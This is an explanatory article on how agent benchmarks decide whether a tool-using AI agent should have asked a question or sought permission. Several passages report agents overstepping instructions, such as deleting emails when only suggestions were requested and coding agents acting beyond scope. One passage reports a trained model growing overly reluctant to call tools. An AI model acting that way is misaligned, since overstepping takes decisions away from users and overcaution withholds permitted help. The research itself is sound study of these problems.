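# How benchmarks decide that a tool-using AI agent should have asked for help

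## What it means to say an agent should have asked

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing an action at each step, such as running a command or sending a message. It carries out these actions with functions called tools. Many agents also have an ask tool, which sends a question to a person and returns the reply while the task is still running. Handing a question or a decision to a person instead of settling it alone is called escalation. Agents make confident mistakes if they escalate too rarely, and are of little use if they escalate all the time. In 2026 several research groups published benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) that measure whether agents ask at the right times.

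*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to generate a company's quarterly report. The request doesn't specify whether the quarters follow the calendar year or the company's fiscal year, which may begin in another month. The agent assumes calendar quarters, spends 30 actions on the table, and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at step two could have prevented the wasted work, and most people would agree that the agent should have asked. If the user had meant calendar quarters, the agent would have made the same assumption with just as little evidence, but the report would have been right. Whether it should have asked in that case is much less clear, and depends on what "should have" means.

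The report is an underspecified task, meaning that its instructions leave out, blur or contradict something that a correct result depends on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains programming and database tasks of this kind and gives agents a function, ask_human(), that takes a question as text and returns text. Commercial products have equivalents, such as the AskUserQuestion tool in the coding agent Claude Code.

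To score how an agent uses its ask tool, a benchmark needs a label for each case that records whether a question was called for. Nobody can determine that label from the run alone. The log of a run contains the agent's actions and their results, but if the agent never asked, the log doesn't show what an answer would have changed. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) describes a system that learns from its earlier questions when another one is worthwhile. The paper acknowledges that the system extrapolates from the outcomes of questions it did ask and cannot recover the true value of one it missed. Somebody therefore has to make the labels, and what they mean depends on the procedure used.

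### Three meanings of "should have asked"

The sentence "the agent should have asked" can express any of these claims:

1. The question was *warranted*. What the agent knew when it had to choose, and what it could have found out by itself, justified asking.
2. The question was *needed*. Without the answer, the task would in fact have failed.
3. The answer *would have improved the result*. The agent would have done better with it than without it, whether or not the task would otherwise have failed.

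A judgment that an agent should have asked has to be based on its situation when it chose whether to ask. The other two claims are about what happened afterwards, or what would have happened. Researchers can easily build a label for one of these claims and then interpret the scores as if they measured another.

The calendar-quarter version of the report is the simplest case in which an agent has good reason to ask but succeeds without the answer. The answer would only have confirmed the table the agent was already building. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect that the agent had good reason to ask. Trinh and colleagues point out that when only correct execution earns points, an agent that makes a lucky guess at a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked.

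Whether an agent needed to ask a question can also depend on luck, and so can change from one attempt to the next. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and let agents try each altered task several times. On some tasks, every attempt failed. On others, labelled "divergent", some attempts succeeded and the attempts ended in different states, so the same question could be needed in one attempt and unnecessary in another.

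A question can also be sensible even if its answer doesn't change the agent's decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built planning tasks in which a person holds facts missing from the agent's records, and used optimisation software to compute what each fact is worth. In one task the agent has to plan a profitable blend of candy, and its records have the wrong price for two ingredients. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. A planner who suspected that the price was out of date would still have had a good reason to ask.

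The other wrong price, for maltose, does change the best blend. A planner who must choose a blend without knowing whether the recorded price or the true one applies can end up about 9% short of the best profit, even with the safest choice. The factory can still make the candy, so the question was not needed, but the answer would have improved the result.

When a task has several gaps, a claim that an answer would have improved the result needs to specify what else the agent had found out by then. Trinh and colleagues put three to five blockers into each task. Each blocker is a registered gap (missing, ambiguous or contradictory information) with a stored answer. They designed the tasks so that an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, which makes every question necessary. Yet an agent that gets one answer and guesses wrongly on the rest still fails, as it would have without asking. Tang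 and colleagues computed a similar effect for a task about planning rides with two vehicles. A 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan for someone who has only the records, but it does for someone who has learned all the other hidden facts.

In the same ride-planning task, one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00 that morning, but the agent's records list its return time as 11:40. A plan that keeps the vehicle out past 10:00 will not work. Nothing in the records looks wrong, so whether the agent should have asked about the return time depends on how often such records are out of date and what anyone has told the agent about that. Reasonable people could disagree, even knowing that the plan failed.

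In another variation on the quarterly report example, the company keeps a handbook on a shared drive that defines its reporting quarters, but the agent never opens it. The missing definition is recoverable information, which means the agent could find it in files, tools or past records. The agent should have looked for it, even though an answer from the user would certainly have improved the report. A question that the agent could settle with a minute's reading is not warranted merely because the agent skipped the reading.

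### The value-of-information rule

The exact rule for warranted questions is that information is worth as much as it improves the decision one makes with it. Gulati and colleagues trace this rule to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied it to questions on technical help forums. In the paper's example, somebody wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The helper knows neither which version of Ubuntu they have nor which wifi card, but it only makes sense to ask about the version, because knowing the wifi card is unlikely to be useful.

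Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the rule for agents built on language models. They write it with gains; the same rule with losses is easier to follow here. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the agent gives to each thing $\theta$ that the user might mean, and $L(\theta, a)$ the loss if the agent takes action $a$ when the user meant $\theta$. An agent that acts at once picks the action with the smallest expected loss:

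$$L_{\text{now}} = \min_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, L(\theta, a)$$

If it asks first, it may get any of several answers $y$. Each answer changes its probabilities to $b_y(\theta)$, and it then picks the best action in their light. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{after}} = \sum_y p(y)\, \min_a \sum_\theta b_y(\theta)\, L(\theta, a)$$

With $c$ for the cost of the question, the agent should ask when $L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{after}} > c$.

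In the quarterly report example, the agent might give calendar quarters a probability of 80% and fiscal quarters 20%. If a wrong table carries a loss of 100 and a question a loss of 10, in arbitrary units, building the calendar table has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and building the fiscal table has one of 80. The lowest expected loss without asking is therefore 20. If the user's reply settles which quarters are meant, the expected loss from a wrong table falls to 0. The agent should ask, because the question removes an expected loss of 20 and adds a loss of 10.

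Over a hundred such reports, an agent that never asks gets about 80 right and 20 wrong, for a total loss of 2,000. An agent that always asks gets every report right and loses 1,000 from asking the questions. But in about 80 of those hundred cases, the user replies "calendar", and the agent builds the table it would have built anyway. A test that compares the report with and without the answer finds no difference in those cases, so it classifies four out of five questions as not needed, even though all hundred were warranted. More careful measurement would not remove this mismatch, because both verdicts are correct about different things.

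A question can also be needed but not warranted. If the chance of fiscal quarters were 5%, the expected loss from going ahead would be 5, which is less than the loss from asking, so the agent would be right to proceed. In one case out of twenty, the report would then fail because the agent hadn't asked.

The break-even point in the example is a 10% chance of error, but it depends on the other values in the formula. If the penalty for a wrong table were only 40, a guess with an 80% chance of being right would be good enough. For this reason, Dong and colleagues object to the common practice of having an agent ask whenever its confidence drops below a fixed threshold. They tested their method on two guessing games. A correct guess was worth 1 in the game about animals and 10 in the game about medical diagnoses, so the same doubt justifies more questions in the medical game.

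Whether the agent should ask also depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose the user is in sales, is unsure how the finance department counts, and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. An agent that follows the answer then has an expected loss of 10 instead of 0, so the saving shrinks to 10, which is too little to justify the question.

Whether an agent should have asked also depends on the chance of correcting a mistake later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When mistakes were easy to correct, its method often rated asking no better than acting at once. In the report example, if the user would spot the wrong quarters immediately and the total loss from fixing them were 30, going ahead would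 have an expected loss of 6, and the agent should start without asking.

The difficulty is that the agent is not given these numbers. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probabilities, researchers can estimate some of the losses from repeated runs, and whoever designs the scoring usually chooses the penalty for asking a question. Pu and colleagues say that penalty should cover the interruption of the person's work, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. Tang and colleagues do without probabilities. They score every possible plan twice, once as if a given fact were true and once as if it were not, pick the plan whose worse score is the least bad, and take that score as the loss from not knowing the fact. This method gives a definite number for each fact, but it counts a remote possibility as much as an even chance, so the number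 alone cannot settle whether a question was warranted.

Occasionally the scoring rules alone determine whether an agent should have asked, and no estimates are needed. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, letting them either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, consulting the expert scored −0.5 at best, while answering alone scored 0 or 1, so consulting was the wrong choice however unsure the model was. All seven models still did so, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. These were quiz questions rather than long tasks with tools, but the label "should not have asked" is very secure in this case.

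People also have trouble separating the quality of a decision from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had participants read about medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes, and rate the thinking behind each choice. Participants gave better ratings to decisions that ended well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original, and found the same effect. Hiding the end of a run from the people who judge whether an agent's question was warranted would help avoid this bias.

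### Asking for a fact and asking for permission

In all these cases the agent asks in order to learn something, but agents also have to ask for permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a generated thumbnail to the Trash, from which the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that. The agent may lack the user's approval to delete the thumbnail permanently, even though it has every relevant fact about the file in both cases. Pochampally therefore scores questions that seek a fact, such as "which of these two files do you mean?", separately from questions that seek permission, such as "may I permanently delete this one?"

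Comparing outcomes works fairly well for questions of fact. If an agent asks whether the user meant calendar or fiscal quarters, the answer determines what the table should contain, and someone can check the table. But when an agent asks for permission and the user says yes, the agent does what it would have done anyway. The question then looks pointless under an outcome test, even if the agent should not have acted without asking.

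*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that oversteps its instruction without causing harm. Emily asks her agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily finds that the deleted emails were promotions and that she has lost nothing important. Judging the run only by its outcome would miss the problem, which is that Emily asked for suggestions and the agent made the decision for her. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took an action outside the instruction. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched pairs of tasks, they did so about as often when the overstep caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did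 (17.9%), so a label that depended on harm would miss many cases.

Research on coding agents supports the same conclusion. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) documents agents that finish the stated task but also take steps the user did not authorize. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents can appear to succeed at more tasks while also acting more often on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope. On a benchmark that scored only success, those agents would appear to have improved.

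One could extend the value-of-information rule to cover permission by adding a loss for acting without consent. But the size of that loss depends on whose decision it was and how much they mind, and one can't determine it by inspecting the finished task.

In practice, the two kinds of question overlap. When an agent in Pochampally's sandbox ended a run with a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval and let the agent continue. Of 227 such questions, 120 were plain requests for permission. The other 107 offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information. After the approval, agents went ahead in 97.5% of the plain cases, but in only 75.0% of the mixed cases and 33.3% of those about timing. The rates were lower mostly because "yes" did not answer the agents' questions. A label that records only that an agent should have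 asked therefore omits what it should have asked for.

### Where the labels come from

Benchmark builders have four sources of labels, and they often combine them. The most direct is withheld information. The builder removes something from the instructions for a task that agents can do, then labels the agent as needing to ask about it. This comes closest to showing that a question was needed, provided the builder has checked that agents fail without the missing information.

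Outcome comparison contrasts a full-information run, in which the agent gets all the information at the start, with a no-answer run, in which it works on the underspecified task and cannot ask questions. The difference between their results comes closest to measuring whether the answer would have improved the result. Tang and colleagues find the same difference by calculation.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person and answers the agent's questions from stored facts. With a simulated user, a benchmark can judge both the question as the agent worded it and whether the answer improved the agent's result. These two judgments can differ. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that search for information, counts how many of an agent's questions were the right ones, and separately how many were right and also helped the agent get past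 the point where it had asked.

Human judgment is the only source that directly measures whether a question was warranted, provided the judges see what the agent could see and nothing later. It is also the obvious source for cases about permission, where asking may make no measurable difference to the outcome. Judges can still disagree, however. Pochampally had three people label every scenario and treats their labels as an informed reference point rather than the truth.

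## Removing information from a task the agent could otherwise do

To withhold information, a benchmark builder needs a task with a known right answer. For the quarterly report, this could be a request which specifies that the company's fiscal year begins in April, along with a correct table to compare the agent's work with. The builder then takes four steps:

1. Check that agents produce the right table from the complete request. If they can't, a later failure may only mean that the task is too hard.
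2. Delete or blur the sentence about the fiscal year.
3. Store the deleted detail, so that the agent can get it by asking.
4. Keep the complete request too, as a case in which the agent has nothing to ask.

The edit determines the labels, so nobody has to read the agent's run to assign them. The agent should ask when it gets the altered request and shouldn't when it gets the complete one. But these labels are right only if the deleted detail affects the result, the agent can't get it elsewhere, and the complete request leaves nothing the agent needs to ask about.

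### Shortening a whole request

The quickest way to remove information from a task is to have a language model shorten the request. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (problem reports) from Python projects on GitHub. Each issue comes with tests that check whether an agent has fixed the problem. Human annotators had already removed issues they considered underspecified, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed the rest were complete. They used all 500, whether or not agents could solve them.

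GPT-4o then summarised each issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words and under 9% of the named entities. Another model call listed the facts missing from each summary. The simulated user answers the agent's questions from the original issue. The original also serves as the case in which the agent shouldn't need to ask.

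This method removes many details at once without establishing which of them matter. The label therefore applies to the whole issue, so a question about a trivial detail fits the label just as well as one about the crucial error message.

The two versions also differ by more than the information removed from the issue. In the full-information runs, agents received the original issue plus the developers' discussion of it, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues added to widen the gap in information between the versions. Part of any advantage in those runs may come from hints that the person who reported the problem never wrote down.

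### Cutting out one detail at a time

Pu and colleagues wanted more control over what goes missing, so their LHAW method removes one or two specific details from a request. They were also stricter about choosing the original tasks. Of the 731 programming tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, they kept the 417 with at least three tests that a correct fix must turn from failing to passing. They then narrowed these to 100 tasks that every reference model had solved at least once in three attempts.

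Pu and colleagues had to relax this standard for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company. Models had fully completed only 7 of the 33 tasks being considered, so the researchers selected 13 tasks on which models reached at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average. An agent's failure on an altered version of these tasks is weaker evidence that it needed the missing detail, because agents often failed the complete version too.

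A language model next splits each request into segments, such as a file name, a threshold or a business rule, and gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 0 if an agent could not possibly recover the value and 1 if the value is obvious. The two scores give a ranking:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

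Suppose the request specifies the name of the file where the agent must save its report. A wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one, so the priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file may be just as critical, but the agent could find it by listing a folder's contents, so its guessability is 0.5, which halves the priority. A convention that everybody follows has a priority of 0, however critical it is. A model estimates these scores from the request, sometimes with the help of an example run, so they help in choosing which details to remove but aren't evidence that an agent needs to ask.

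Pu and colleagues remove a segment in one of three ways. *Delete* takes it out, *vaguify* puts vague language in its place, and *genericize* substitutes a generic phrase. One of their examples is a spreadsheet task that specifies the colour of the header cells and the alignment of the values:

| Version | Colour of the header cells | Alignment of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
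| Delete | no colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

The table shows that the results can be uneven. After the deletion, the agent has to make sure that all values are "in their cells", as they already are in any spreadsheet. It might notice that a word is missing, or reasonably conclude that there is nothing to do. The vague version still says "centered", which most people would take to mean horizontally.

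How the information is removed also affects how often agents fail. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of altered office tasks when the information was deleted, 27.5% when it was replaced with a generic phrase and 19.2% when it was replaced with a vague one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas an outright omission is easier to notice. They used deletion for the 285 altered tasks they released.

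Deleting information can also leave a different task that is complete in itself. If "find me all users between the age of 18 and 34" becomes "find me all users", the agent has no reason to suspect an age limit. It will return the wrong list, but it would be unfair to say it should have asked. Pu and colleagues use a language model to filter out such cases.

### Having experts write the gaps

For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues took programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and database questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent has to write queries in SQL. They picked tasks for which top models, given all the information, succeeded at least once in three attempts about 85% of the time. Trained human experts then inserted three to five blockers into each task. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half programming and half database, with 1,131 blockers in total.

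Of these blockers, 42% involve missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which could cover different countries depending on who is asking. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California. For each blocker, the experts stored a description, the exact answer and several ways an agent might phrase the question, so that the answering tool can recognise it.

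Unlike Pu and colleagues, the experts could change the agent's environment as well as its instructions. They edited code, database contents and notes on business rules, and flattened the code's change history so that the agent could not look up the answer there. They were not allowed to leave placeholders such as "TODO", which would have revealed that something was missing.

Reviewers rejected any blocker that failed one of seven criteria:

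- Realism: the gap could plausibly occur in real work.
- Criticality: a solution that ignores the gap is wrong or unusable.
- Objectivity: the gap has a single, exact answer.
- Vast search space: the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every option.
- Independence: the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.
- No contamination: the answer doesn't appear in, or follow from, anything the agent can read.
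- Non-contrived: the gap grows out of the existing task instead of adding a requirement that no reasonable engineer would think of.

Each task went through five or six rounds of human review. This takes far more work than asking a model for a summary, but it labels each gap rather than the request as a whole.

HiL-Bench, however, leaves out step four. Every task has at least three blockers, so the benchmark can penalise irrelevant questions but can't show whether an agent would ask no questions when the instructions are complete.

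### The two admission tests in HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues also ran agents on each task before including it. The necessity test requires that reference models without the ask tool pass the task no more than 5% of the time. If they pass more often, they have probably found or guessed the answers. The sufficiency test requires that at least one model pass nearly 90% of the time when given all the stored answers at the start. If no model can do that, something other than the blockers is making the task hard.

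Together, the tests are good evidence that agents need the stored answers as a set, but much weaker evidence that they need the answer to any single blocker. Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent can guess each one correctly 45% of the time. If the guesses are independent, it gets all four right in only 0.45⁴ ≈ 4% of its attempts, so the task passes the necessity test. A task with one impossible gap and three trivial ones would also pass.

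The criteria are meant to keep such gaps out, so the label for an individual blocker depends mostly on the reviewers' judgment. A direct test would be to give the agent all the answers except one and see whether it fails. A task with four blockers would need four more sets of runs.

A task also passes the sufficiency test if just one model completes it with full information. On the programming tasks, three of the four models that Trinh and colleagues studied passed only 67% to 69% with full information. So even when a task cannot be done without asking, an agent that failed without asking might have failed anyway.

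Trinh and colleagues also tested whether agents can spot the blockers from the instructions alone. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ask tool and the descriptions of the SQL tasks, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the business notes. Its blocker recall, the share of blockers that its questions addressed, fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the text of the request.

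This result supports the benchmark's design, in which gaps emerge as the agent works. But it comes from one model on one kind of task, and an agent without database access may also behave differently because it can't do the job at all. The pit-stop example suggests why exploration matters. The question plainly leaves "quick" undefined, but an agent with a database has good reason to expect to find the definition there. Asking becomes warranted once the agent has looked and found nothing, so the blocker's label is right for the task as a whole but not for every moment of the run.

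### Puzzles in which the need to ask can be proved

The need for trial runs disappears if the builder can prove that information is missing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, do this with puzzles that they can write as variables, known values and rules connecting them. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If $x_0$ is the number she started with, $x_1$ the number she ate and $y$ the number left, the puzzle amounts to

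$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1$$

Nobody can work out $y$ without $x_0$, so asking for $x_0$ solves the puzzle. Asking for $x_1$ is pointless because its value is already known.

More generally, let $C$ stand for the rules and $A$ for the known values. A puzzle is underspecified if $C$ and $A$ together don't determine the target $y$. A set of variables $S$ is sufficient if learning their values would settle it:

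$$C \land A \land \text{Known}(S) \Rightarrow \text{Known}(y)$$

Li and colleagues use puzzles that can be solved once the agent learns the value of one missing variable, so one question is enough. If several variables would each be enough, asking about any of them counts as correct.

A program constructs these puzzles by searching backwards from the answer. In the logic puzzles, the agent has to decide whether a claim about Alice is true, using rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The program finds the sets of facts that would prove the claim and the sets that would refute it. It then withholds a fact that would settle whether the claim is true, and checks that the remaining facts neither prove nor refute it.

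The planning puzzles involve stacking blocks. The agent knows only part of the starting arrangement and has to find the shortest sequence of moves to a goal. In some puzzles, the shortest sequence is the same however the unknown blocks are arranged. These are unusually clear cases of missing information that the agent doesn't need, and the right answer is "No questions needed".

Whether the agent needs to ask also depends on what counts as success. Li and colleagues point out that some sequence of moves leads to the goal from any starting arrangement. If every working plan were acceptable, instead of only the shortest, the agent would never need information. The same is true of less tidy tasks. If the test of the quarterly report accepted any clearly labelled table, the agent would not need to ask about fiscal quarters.

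For school mathematics, people had to translate the word problems into equations, and the proof depends on the accuracy of those translations. Li and colleagues first had annotators solve each problem, and discarded any that an annotator found too ambiguous to solve or answered differently from the official solution. They then withheld one value that the solution requires, along with any irrelevant values, so the agent has to recognise which of several unknown quantities it needs.

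These labels are the most certain in this group, but they establish only that the known facts do not determine the answer. An agent could still guess a true-or-false claim correctly half the time, so the proof doesn't show that it will fail without asking. The proof is better evidence that a question is warranted, since it concerns what the agent could have known. The tasks that allow this certainty are less realistic. The agent picks its question from a list and has no files to search, so it never has to decide whether to keep looking or ask.

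### Turns in which no function call is right

Function-calling tests check whether a model selects the right function and fills in its inputs correctly. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a model can hold back from calling a function during a longer conversation. Such tests compare the model's behaviour with a reference run that lists the right calls for each turn.

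A benchmark builder can mark a turn as missing required information by leaving its list of reference function calls empty. Suppose the user asks for a flight to Paris without giving a date, which the booking function requires. The reference list for that turn contains no calls, so a model that makes up a date and books the flight gets the turn wrong.

A program can easily check that a turn contains no tool calls, but this check requires only that the model not act. A model that asks for the missing date passes, but so might one that refuses to help or gives irrelevant information. The When2Call benchmark avoids this confusion by distinguishing four responses that can be correct: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, or saying that the available tools can't meet the request.

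An experiment by Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, shows why a high score for holding back can mislead. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a small model to choose among these four responses, using a standard reward for correct decisions, and tested it on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of conversations in which a model can use tools. Training raised the model's score on cases with insufficient information from 90.8 to 96.0 but lowered its overall score from 52.9 to 39.4. The model had become too reluctant to use its tools, which helps only in cases where it shouldn't act.

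Zhou and colleagues also added four-way labels to longer conversations for use in training. A language model read the record of each conversation and labelled at most two important turns. To keep tool calls from dominating the labels, the researchers gave the model a running count of each label and instructed it to prefer the rarer ones when several turns were equally useful. This makes the training data more balanced, but it also makes the proportion of "ask" labels a poor guide to how often agents in such conversations should ask.

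### Information the agent could have found itself

The main problem with all labels based on removal is that the agent may still be able to find the removed information. If the builder deletes the fiscal year from the request but leaves it in the company's handbook, the benchmark penalizes an agent that looks it up instead of asking and credits one that asks straight away.

LHAW alters only the request, so, as Pu and colleagues acknowledge, agents may be able to infer what is missing by exploring, for example by listing the files in a folder. Sometimes they can infer it from the request itself. In one of the paper's examples, the original request asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a file of salary rates, and to put the results in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The altered version drops the instruction to calculate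 earnings but keeps both files and both column headings. The agent is expected to ask what calculation to perform, which most readers could work out from the headings.

Pu and colleagues deal with this by running agents on the altered tasks and classing a gap as benign if the agents reliably fill it. This identifies the details that agents do recover, but not those they could have recovered with a proper search. If the handbook is on the shared drive and no agent opens it, every run fails just as it would if the handbook didn't exist.

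Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how results differ when an agent gets information from the user that it could have found itself. Their simulated user knows which files have to be changed, which the agent can also work out from the code. Depending on the model, agents obtained these file locations from the user on 9% to 31% of the issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues where it obtained them and 37.9% of the others. Deepseek-v2 solved 13.2% and 4.6%, respectively.

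The agents chose when to ask, so other differences between the issues may explain part of this gap. Still, these figures illustrate how an answer can improve the result even when the question wasn't warranted. Labeling questions by whether the answers improved the result would reward an agent for asking the user for information it could find itself. One of the stronger models, Qwen 3 Coder, didn't improve with the file locations. It solved 52.4% of the issues with them and 55.4% without them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it often went back and searched the code anyway.

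The result also depends on how many turns an agent has in which to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count only the first three turns when they measure whether agents detect missing information. An agent that searched the code for ten turns before asking would be counted as having failed to detect it, although a considerate colleague would also search first.

A model may also supply missing details from memory. One shortened issue concerned how a program interprets two-digit years in dates. Qwen 3 Coder used its knowledge of internet standards to assume which rule the issue referred to, and wrote a correct fix without the missing details. Such general knowledge would be just as useful in real work. But if a model saw the same issue and its solution in training, its success is no evidence of whether a new user's request would have needed a question. Trinh and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro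 over SWE-bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of the Verified problems.

Trinh and colleagues try to exclude all recoverable answers with their rule against contamination and their necessity test. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes them and labels them separately. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, owned by an invented user named Jordan Avery. The agent receives a log of 3,051 actions Jordan has taken on the phone and can also ask a simulated Jordan questions.

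Each detail missing from a request is either inferable (the agent can work it out from the log) or ask-only (only the user can supply it). If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, so asking about it counts against the agent. The agent has to ask for the time and the number of guests, because they depend on the occasion. In about four out of ten tasks, every missing detail is inferable, so the agent doesn't need to ask for any.

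To make these labels, coding agents drafted the tasks, and human experts then checked every missing detail. An inferable detail had to be supported by an explicit statement or a dominant pattern in the log. For ask-only details, the experts confirmed that the log did not contain the answer and, where possible, chose a value different from the app's default, so that an agent couldn't succeed just by pressing "confirm". Other experts then carried out the tasks in the simulator.

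Ning and colleagues also varied how much of the log the agent could see. When one model saw the 50 most relevant events instead of none, its score on inferable details rose from 35% to 63%, while its score on ask-only details barely changed. This is the pattern to expect if the experts labeled the details correctly.

Their main experiments give the agent the whole log at the start, so they don't test how well it decides how long to search, as real agents must. A detail that is one click away and a detail somewhere in five years of email are both recoverable, but an agent might reasonably ask about the second if the user could answer in a few seconds. Labeling details only as recoverable or not recoverable ignores the effort needed to find them.

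### What the selection leaves out

These benchmarks have clear labels partly because their builders discard cases that people would argue about. Trinh and colleagues reject any gap whose answer an experienced developer could guess, such as a limit of three retries or the use of port 8080, a common default for web servers. They would probably also reject the choice between calendar and fiscal quarters, since there are only two options and one is the natural assumption. Yet under the value-of-information rule, an agent with an 80% chance of guessing right should still ask if a mistake would be serious enough. HiL-Bench mostly tests whether agents ask when they have no good guess, because those cases are easier to label than ones where an agent has a good guess but should still ask.

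Requiring a single exact answer also excludes many tasks where an agent might need to ask for help. A user who wants a report "suitable for the board" may not know exactly what that means until they see a draft. A good assistant might ask about length or tone, but the benchmark would have no stored value to compare the answer with.

Ning and colleagues similarly revised the log wherever the evidence for one of Jordan's preferences was weak or mixed, until it supported a clear preference. This makes the "inferable" label defensible, but it removes cases where it is hard to decide whether to ask. For example, if someone has ordered from one restaurant five times and another four times, "my usual" could mean either.

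Some cases remain debatable. In ten tasks, Jordan's habits have changed. For instance, most past flights were in window seats, but the recent ones were all in aisle seats. Ning and colleagues expect the agent to follow the recent trend. Many people would, but checking before buying the ticket would also be reasonable.

There are good reasons to remove disputed cases. Li and colleagues argue that a model's choice can't be scored objectively when the right question depends on context and personal preference. Scores from a benchmark full of such cases would be impossible to interpret. But this means a company can't use a high score on clear cases to predict how an agent will handle unclear ones, and there is no reason to assume that the labels for unclear cases would be as reliable.

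### Artificial gaps and natural ones

Even a benchmark with clean labels can contain gaps unlike those that users leave. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real GitHub issues that annotators had judged underspecified. The real issues more often contained code, error messages, steps for reproducing the problem, links, and unfinished or rambling sentences. The shortened issues were abstract because summarizing had removed most of the technical detail.

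Real issues contain more clues than the summaries, so an agent may be able to reconstruct what is missing, for example by running the code and reading the error. A question that is warranted on a summary might therefore be unnecessary on a real issue with the same gap. The summaries are also much shorter than the intact issues, so an agent could score well by asking about every short request, without understanding what is missing. Most of the models tested still failed to distinguish summaries from intact issues reliably, but a better score from a later model wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment.

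Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that some real issues contain just as little information. One from SymPy, a mathematics program, contains little more than the statement that a certain type of function needs to be printable as plain text. They also argue that the missing links should matter little because their agents can't open web pages.

They did not test agents on the naturally vague issues, since these have no complete version to compare with. Benchmarks made by removing information generally face this difficulty. The builder knows the missing information because the builder removed it, but when a real user leaves something out, often nobody has written down what the user meant.

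### Flaws in the original tasks

The label "no question needed" can also be wrong if the intact task is flawed. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the SWE-bench Verified tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Those tests belong to the same set of 500 issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat as complete.

A test may reject a correct solution because it checks for something the issue never mentioned. For example, an issue might ask for an error message when a date is invalid, while the test accepts only one exact wording. The intact issue is then underspecified too. An agent would have good reason to ask about the wording, but the benchmark would record the question as unnecessary. The agent might not even get an answer, since the simulated user knows only the issue, the developers' discussion and the file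 locations.

OpenAI's finding covers only the tests it audited, so it doesn't give the share of faulty labels among all 500 issues. A faulty test also doesn't always mean the agent should have asked a question, because some tests may be too narrow in ways that neither the user nor the agent could have foreseen. A comparison between full-information and no-answer runs is partly protected from faulty tests, since such a test can make both runs fail, but the "no question needed" label has no such protection because it depends entirely on the assumption that the original issue was complete.

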